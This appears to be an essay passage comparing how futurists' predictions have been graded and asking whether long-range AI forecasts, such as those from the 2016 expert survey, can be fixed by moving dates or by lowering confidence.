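Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* mainly covers professional futurists, including Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku. Luu judged that most of those who had made enough concrete predictions were right about 10% of the time or less, with Kurzweil at about 7%. He found much better forecasts from people with deep knowledge of a particular subject, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the Microsoft executives whose internal memos later became public in court. He also reviewed Arb's marks and thought many were generous to vague or easy predictions.

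Part of the disagreement comes from which forecasters they chose. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were novelists who made predictions on the side, while people like Kaku built careers on bold visions of the future. Audiences reward futurists for striking predictions, which are usually less likely to come true. Luu already knew of his better forecasters because their predictions had impressed him or others, so they were not a random sample of people with deep knowledge. His comparison shows that good long-range forecasts exist, but it is weaker evidence about how to identify them in advance.

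Differences in grading explain at least as much of the variation in accuracy scores as differences between forecasters. Kurzweil graded his own predictions 86% correct, while Armstrong's volunteers put the figure at about half or a quarter, and Luu put it at 7%. These graders did not all use the same list of predictions, but their scores still differ far more than the ones Arb gave Asimov and Heinlein. Suppose a writer predicts that by 2009 most people will dictate text to their computers, and by then the software exists but few people use it. A generous grader would call the prediction partly right, while a strict grader would call it wrong because it was about what people would do.

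They also set different standards for success. Karnofsky asked whether the forecasts were bad enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasting altogether, while Luu asked whether anyone should rely on them. A writer who gets 40% of specific twenty-year predictions right has done far better than chance, since most specific claims about the future are false, but a reader who acts on those predictions will be wrong more often than right. Luu has the stronger argument on whether to trust a famous futurist's unsupported word. Karnofsky's narrower conclusion still holds, because a low score for people who rarely explained their methods or gave probabilities is weak evidence about forecasters who do both.

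### Can a single correction fix the errors?

Long-range AI forecasts have erred in both directions, so a reader can't correct them all with the same adjustment. Simon's early forecasts were too optimistic, and their horizons needed multiplying by four. In the 2016 survey, the forecast horizon for AI's success in the Putnam contest was almost four times too long. Applying Simon's correction to it would have moved the predicted date to about 2150.

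Even within that survey, no single correction would have fixed all the forecasts. AI reached the mathematics milestone in about a quarter of the time given by the median forecast, while the laundry milestone has already taken nearly twice as long as forecast. In Levermore's test, which covered the years to 2023, making every forecast slower or faster also made the score worse. The biological anchors report and *AI 2027* were both careful forecasts by people who took rapid progress seriously, but the first was apparently too slow and the second was too fast.

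A separate correction for each kind of task fits the record better than a single correction for all of them. Since 2016 researchers have tended to predict progress in text, code and mathematics too late and progress in robotics too early. But this pattern was identified from the results, and it might not have helped forecasters in 2016. Games were then the obvious area of fast progress, because AlphaGo had just beaten a Go champion. The survey's respondents gave some of their earliest dates to poker, Angry Birds, laundry and StarCraft, and only poker clearly arrived on time. Forecasters who now move every mathematics date earlier and every robotics date later are assuming that the areas of fast and slow progress won't change places again by 2036.

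Reducing confidence has more support than moving the dates. Suppose every 90% in the ten-year forecasts in Levermore's list became 70%, and every 10% became 30%. The Brier score would improve from 0.33 to 0.27 if none of the five doubtful milestones counts as feasible, and would worsen only from 0.20 to 0.21 if all five count. This adjustment also comes from looking at the results, but it helps with errors in both directions, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which way the next one will go.
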